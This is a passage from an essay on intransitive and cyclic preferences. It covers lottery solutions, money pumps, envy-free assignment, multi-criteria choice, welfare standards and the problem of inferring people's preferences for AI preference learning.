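Suppose the job candidate of 1955 has φ(A, B) = 3, φ(B, C) = 2 and φ(C, A) = 1. We can infer the relative sizes of these strengths from his choices, without relying on introspection. If he is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 2/5 chance of A and a 3/5 chance of C, then 2/5 × φ(A, B) must equal 3/5 × φ(B, C), so φ(A, B) is one and a half times φ(B, C).

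Whichever contract he picks, he prefers another one. Now let him choose a lottery with probabilities a, b and c of the three contracts. Its strength against each contract is:

- against A: c − 3b
- against B: 3a − 2c
- against C: 2b − a

He has nothing better to switch to if none of these is negative. That requires c ≥ 3b, 3a ≥ 2c and 2b ≥ a. Together these give 3a ≥ 2c ≥ 6b ≥ 3a, so all three must be equalities. The only solution is a = 1/3, b = 1/6 and c = 1/2. Each contract's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two, so the assistant professorship is the most likely because his preference for A over B is the strongest of the three.

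A lottery like this exists for any finite number of options. The proof uses a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player who names x against y receives φ(x, y) from the other. The rules treat both players alike, so neither has an advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that a player can pick options at random with probabilities that don't lose on average against anything the opponent does, and these probabilities define the lottery.

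Brandl and Brandt also prove that someone with such preferences can choose consistently from different menus. This is compatible with the earlier finding that property α rules out cyclic choices, because they assume that a menu with A, B and C on it also includes every lottery over them. From that menu the candidate takes the lottery above, which isn't on any menu made from only two contracts, so property α doesn't restrict what he chooses from those menus.

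### Is a lottery a credible answer to a cycle?

Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, objects to money-pump arguments against this model because they add strategy and deception to a basic problem of choice. Brandl and Brandt add that the candidate in a money pump chooses between only two contracts at a time. If he could choose from all the lotteries at once, he would take the best one and would not be tempted to exchange it.

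The lottery protects the candidate only if he also refuses trades he is indifferent to. The strength of his preference between the lottery and each of A, B and C is zero, so his preferences give him no reason to draw lots rather than take any one of the contracts. The dean could let him trade the lottery for B at no charge, charge him to trade B for A and then A for C, and finally let him trade C for the lottery at no charge. The candidate has no objection to the free trades and wants the ones he pays for.

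He also can't put off the draw forever. Before the draw, he has nothing better to switch to, but if he draws C, he will prefer B, and the dean can charge him for the switch.

Mixing makes more sense when a person or group can adopt the mixture itself. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates must divide a nation's budget between education, transport, health and the military. Among four proposals, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The solution gives weights of 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B and 2/3 to C. The delegates don't have to draw lots, because they can combine the proposals into one budget with 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military. Someone with cyclic preferences about how to spend her evenings could divide her week in the same way.

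But the theory then assumes that the value of a mixture depends only on how the proposals compare with each other. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that this leaves out diminishing returns and departments that depend on each other's work. For example, many people divide their evenings among different activities because the third concert in a week is less fun than the first.

Fishburn thought that decision theorists' aversion to cyclic preferences in individuals was unjustified. SSB utility supports his view insofar as it is a precise theory of such preferences, but it is much less useful for helping the candidate choose a job.

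### What markets lose

Models without transitivity still rule out some combinations of purchases. According to *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, purchases fit a well-behaved function of pairs exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom forbids buying x when y is affordable and, on another occasion, buying y when x is affordable. The shopper who bought the more expensive fruit each week violates it, so dropping transitivity doesn't account for her choices. Dropping transitivity allows only longer chains of contradictory purchases, so it wouldn't account for the inconsistencies of Anna or anyone else in the Dutch experiment, which had just two goods.

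The loss is greater when several people have to share. Suppose three flatmates must divide three rooms and cannot pay each other. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed giving everyone the same amount of play money to spend on chances of getting each room. If everyone maximises expected utility, there are prices at which the result is envy-free (nobody prefers another person's chances to their own) and efficient (no other arrangement is better for someone and worse for nobody).

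In *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) prove that these two properties can conflict when preferences are intransitive. In their example, two people rank the rooms in the order a, b, c. The third person prefers b to a and a to c, but is indifferent between b and c. With equal budgets, the market can lead to the first row of each pair below.

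| Person | Arrangement | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Market | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First and second | Alternative | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Third | Market | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Third | Alternative | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The alternative is better for the first two people. The third is indifferent, because his half chance of b and half chance of c is exactly as good to him as any room or lottery. The market arrangement is therefore inefficient. But under the alternative he gets room c for certain, and he envies the others because he prefers a to c. With transitive preferences, he couldn't be indifferent between his old chances and room c, prefer the others' chances to room c, and yet not have envied them before.

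Becker and colleagues show that no arrangement is both efficient and envy-free for these three people. But they can always find an envy-free arrangement where no alternative would make everyone better off. They can also find one that is fully efficient under a mild extra condition, which people meet whenever their preferences over the rooms themselves are transitive.

### Several rankings in one person

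Another group of models keeps transitive rankings but gives each person more than one. A person can hold these rankings at the same time, rather than switching between them from day to day like Schelling's alternating selves. The candidate cares about both prestige and salary, and ranks the contracts A, B, C by prestige and C, B, A by salary.

In 2002 Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler asked how many rankings it takes to explain a set of choices, if each choice has to be the best option on its menu according to at least one ranking. The candidate's choices take two rankings. A ranking by prestige explains why he takes A over B and B over C, and a ranking by salary explains why he takes C over A.

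The model can explain any pattern of choice if it has enough rankings, for example one for each option with that option at the top. Kalai and colleagues show that n − 1 rankings are always enough for n options, but that as n grows, nearly all possible patterns of choice need that many. Explaining someone's choices with two rankings is therefore informative if there are 20 options, but not if there are three, because two rankings can explain any choices among three options. The model also doesn't predict which ranking a person will use on a new menu, and it gives no probabilities, unlike the models of random choice among orderings that researchers tested on Tversky's gambles.

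Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti (2007) fixed the order in which a person uses the criteria. In the simplest version, one criterion removes some options and another picks from the rest. For example, the candidate might first cross out any contract that pays at least $1,000 less than another on offer, then take the most prestigious contract left.

| Menu | Crossed out for pay | Left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
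| A and B | None | A, B | A |
| B and C | None | B, C | B |
| A and C | A | C | C |
| A, B and C | A | B, C | B |

This explains the cycle and predicts that he would take the associate professorship if offered all three contracts. If he used either prestige or salary alone on each menu, he would take the full or the assistant professorship instead, so asking him to choose among all three could distinguish the two accounts.

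The sequential model also can't explain the diner who switched to the other wine when a much more expensive one joined the list, if he would choose his original wine over either of the others when offered only those two. Neither of the other wines could then have removed his original one at the first stage, and it would have won at the second. With three options, a single ranking allows six of the 24 possible patterns of choice, a two-stage rule allows 12, and two interchangeable rankings allow all 24.

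The drawback of the sequential model is that an option can affect the choice even when nobody takes it. The candidate chooses A over B, but adding C to the list makes him choose B. A dean who wants to fill the associate professorship can therefore influence his choice by mentioning the assistant professorship first.

Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* shows that having several criteria can cause trouble even with two options. A voter compares candidates X and Y on three issues, using five criteria such as experience and negotiating skill. On three of the criteria, X is better on two of the three issues. On the other two criteria, Y is better on every issue. If the voter counts by criterion, X wins three to two. But on each issue, Y is better on three of the five criteria, so Y wins all three issues if she counts by issue. Nurmi concludes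 that this voter may reasonably have no preference. The voter could also count all 15 comparisons together, which puts Y ahead nine to six, but the criteria don't determine which way she should count.

### Judging what is good for someone with no single ranking

Economists usually count a change as good for someone if it moves her up her own ranking. If she has no single ranking, they need another standard. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed one based only on choices. It ranks x above y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever her state and however the options are presented.

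This ranking can't contain a cycle. If it did, the person would have to choose something from a menu of all the options in the cycle, and whatever she chose would rank below another option on that menu. But the ranking can be intransitive, as it is for the job candidate who chooses B from the full list. He never takes C when B is available, and never takes A when C is available, so B ranks above C and C above A. Yet he takes A when only A and B are on offer, so B doesn't rank above A.

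The standard does not rank relief against no relief for Schelling's woman in labour, because she refuses relief during pregnancy and accepts it in labour, although both options are available each time. It does rank some other outcomes. She would never choose relief with a $55 loss if she could have the same relief for free, so by this standard the hospital made her worse off by charging her to lock the cupboard and again to unlock it. When she has a separate ranking in each state, the standard works like a unanimity rule across those rankings.

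Bernheim and Rangel also allow economists to set aside choices that people make while misinformed or confused. If we set aside what the woman says in labour, refusing pain relief ranks higher, and if we set aside what she said beforehand, accepting it ranks higher. Pain is a less clear reason to discount a choice than misunderstanding the facts, so the method needs a separate argument about which of her judgements the pain distorts.

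A cautious standard may also give little guidance on many ordinary purchases. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) describes an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec on how much money people wanted for listening to an annoying noise. The researchers first asked each person whether they would listen for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number. People with numbers above the median then asked for 60% more than the others. Sugden suggests that there may be no underlying price to discover.

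He therefore measures how well off people are by their opportunities, not by whether they get what they prefer. His example is Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Joe likes risk when he is unhappy and dislikes it when he is happy, and his mood changes unpredictably. Sugden gives the outcomes these values:

| Outcome | Value to unhappy Joe | Value to happy Joe |
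|---|---|---|
| Never buys | 0 | 0 |
| Buys and sells back | −1 | −1 |
| Buys and keeps | 2 | −2 |

Suppose Joe starts out unhappy and has an even chance of being happy later. He buys, and half the time he sells at a loss. Unhappy Joe would like to ban selling, and happy Joe would like to ban buying. Under any weighted average of the two Joes' values, one of the bans is better than leaving him free.

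Sugden still thinks Joe can reasonably want to be free. Joe wanted to buy when he bought and wanted to sell when he sold, and he need not disown either wish. On this view, Joe as a lasting person is just whoever he is at each moment, and he values being able to do what he wants when he wants it. Sugden agrees that buying and selling back is worse than never buying, but he denies that this makes it good for Joe to lose the opportunity.

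This fits a chilled drink or a lottery ticket better than it fits childbirth. Under Sugden's rule, removing an option is never an improvement, and he accepts that an opportunity to restrict oneself therefore has no value. The locked cupboard and the Christmas savings accounts would then be worthless to the people who wanted them. Sugden treats such cases as exceptions, in which people disavow a preference they expect to have, and he suggests treating the later self as a different person. But we would first have to know whether the woman disavows her wish for pain relief, and she would answer differently in pregnancy and in labour.

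### Inferring what inconsistent people want

Someone who wants to help Joe without asking him has to infer his wishes from what he does. AI researchers have the same problem when they build systems that learn people's preferences from their behavior. If such a system is built on the assumption that people always choose what they want most, it will count every lapse as evidence of what they want.

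In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built known biases into a method for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. They imagined a person who walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A program that assumes consistent preferences has to explain this as if he had wanted the doughnuts all along. If the program instead allows for hyperbolic discounting, it can infer that he prefers the café but gives in when a doughnut is close. It can also infer that someone who takes a longer route to the café is avoiding temptation. The method works if the researchers have included the right biases.

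Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that that list can't be inferred from behaviour. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The woman's two choices illustrate this.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
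|---|---|
| Relief | Badly in pregnancy, well in labour |
| No relief | Well in pregnancy, badly in labour |
| To refuse in pregnancy and accept in labour, for its own sake | Perfectly |
| To accept in pregnancy and refuse in labour, for its own sake | As badly as possible |

All four rows predict what she did. Watching a second birth wouldn't help, because each row can extend to cover whatever she does next.

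Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the last two rows, silly as they look. A reward for doing exactly what she does is hardly more complicated than a description of her behaviour, as with the utility function for the twitching robot, and the fourth row only adds a minus sign. An account with realistic wants and errors is likely to be more complicated than either. They conclude that an observer must add assumptions about what counts as an error, and that these can't come from behaviour alone.

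People constantly make such assumptions about one another, usually with success, so the theorem doesn't make the task hopeless. It is still unclear how much a machine needs to be told. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues used simulated people to test whether a program could learn people's biases from data along with their wants. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required an approximate planning method that lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in late 2024 that even when we know someone is a hyperbolic discounter, her behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about what she wants to determine which course of action would serve her best.

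An observer who only needs to predict choices can avoid the problem. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists three reasons why people with ordinary utilities may look inconsistent: the options are too alike to tell apart, the answers are noisy, or the person has several utilities at once. For preferences that really are intransitive, a program can learn a skew-symmetric function of pairs instead of a utility for each option. It can then predict that the candidate will take C over A, whether or not he should.

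Developers often train a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, usually by giving every answer a single score. Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) proposed aiming instead for the lottery over answers that no other lottery beats by majority, which is the solution Brandl and Brandt gave for the budget. Drawing lots is less awkward here than for a job, because a language model already varies its answers to the same question. But the lottery reflects the judges' choices, including their mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies.

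### Is transitivity only a modelling choice?

Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, argues that we should stop asking whether transitivity is true of rational people. He regards the axiom as an idealisation, a deliberate simplification like a frictionless surface in physics, and thinks its value depends on the purpose of the model. It may work well for explaining choices within a narrow set of options but badly for predicting what a foraging animal will eat next.

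Veit points out that "rational" means different things in different fields. Psychologists look at how people reason, economists at whether choices are consistent, and biologists at whether behaviour helps an animal survive and reproduce. He also notes that in 1991 Fishburn expected a few general models to win out eventually. Veit says none has, and he counts the variety as a success.

Some philosophers think transitivity is part of what "prefer" means. Donald Davidson compared preference to length. We couldn't measure length if "longer than" weren't transitive, so we interpret it in a way that makes it transitive, and he thought we should treat preference the same way. The economist Paul Anand countered that a low-ranked sports team may have just the right players to beat the champions, and nobody finds this incoherent. Veit thinks both comparisons are metaphors and that neither settles how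 preferences must behave.

This argument is persuasive when the goal is description or prediction. An economist studying food purchases can assume transitivity if it gives accurate forecasts, and a biologist can drop it if it doesn't, without either having to refute the other.

The objection is that a requirement of rationality serves a different purpose from a model. Gustafsson claims that someone with cyclic preferences is making a mistake, not that transitive models predict well, so the accuracy of forecasts has no bearing on his claim. Fishburn directly rejected transitivity as a requirement of rationality. Becker and colleagues quote his remark that he had long ago "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory". Either Gustafsson or Fishburn must be wrong about what rationality requires, unless they mean different things by "rationality".

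Veit could reply that giving advice is one more purpose, and that we should keep transitivity in models used for advice when it leads to good advice. But then someone has to say what good advice is for a person with cyclic preferences. Telling the self-torturer that transitivity suits some models and not others doesn't help her decide whether to turn the dial again.
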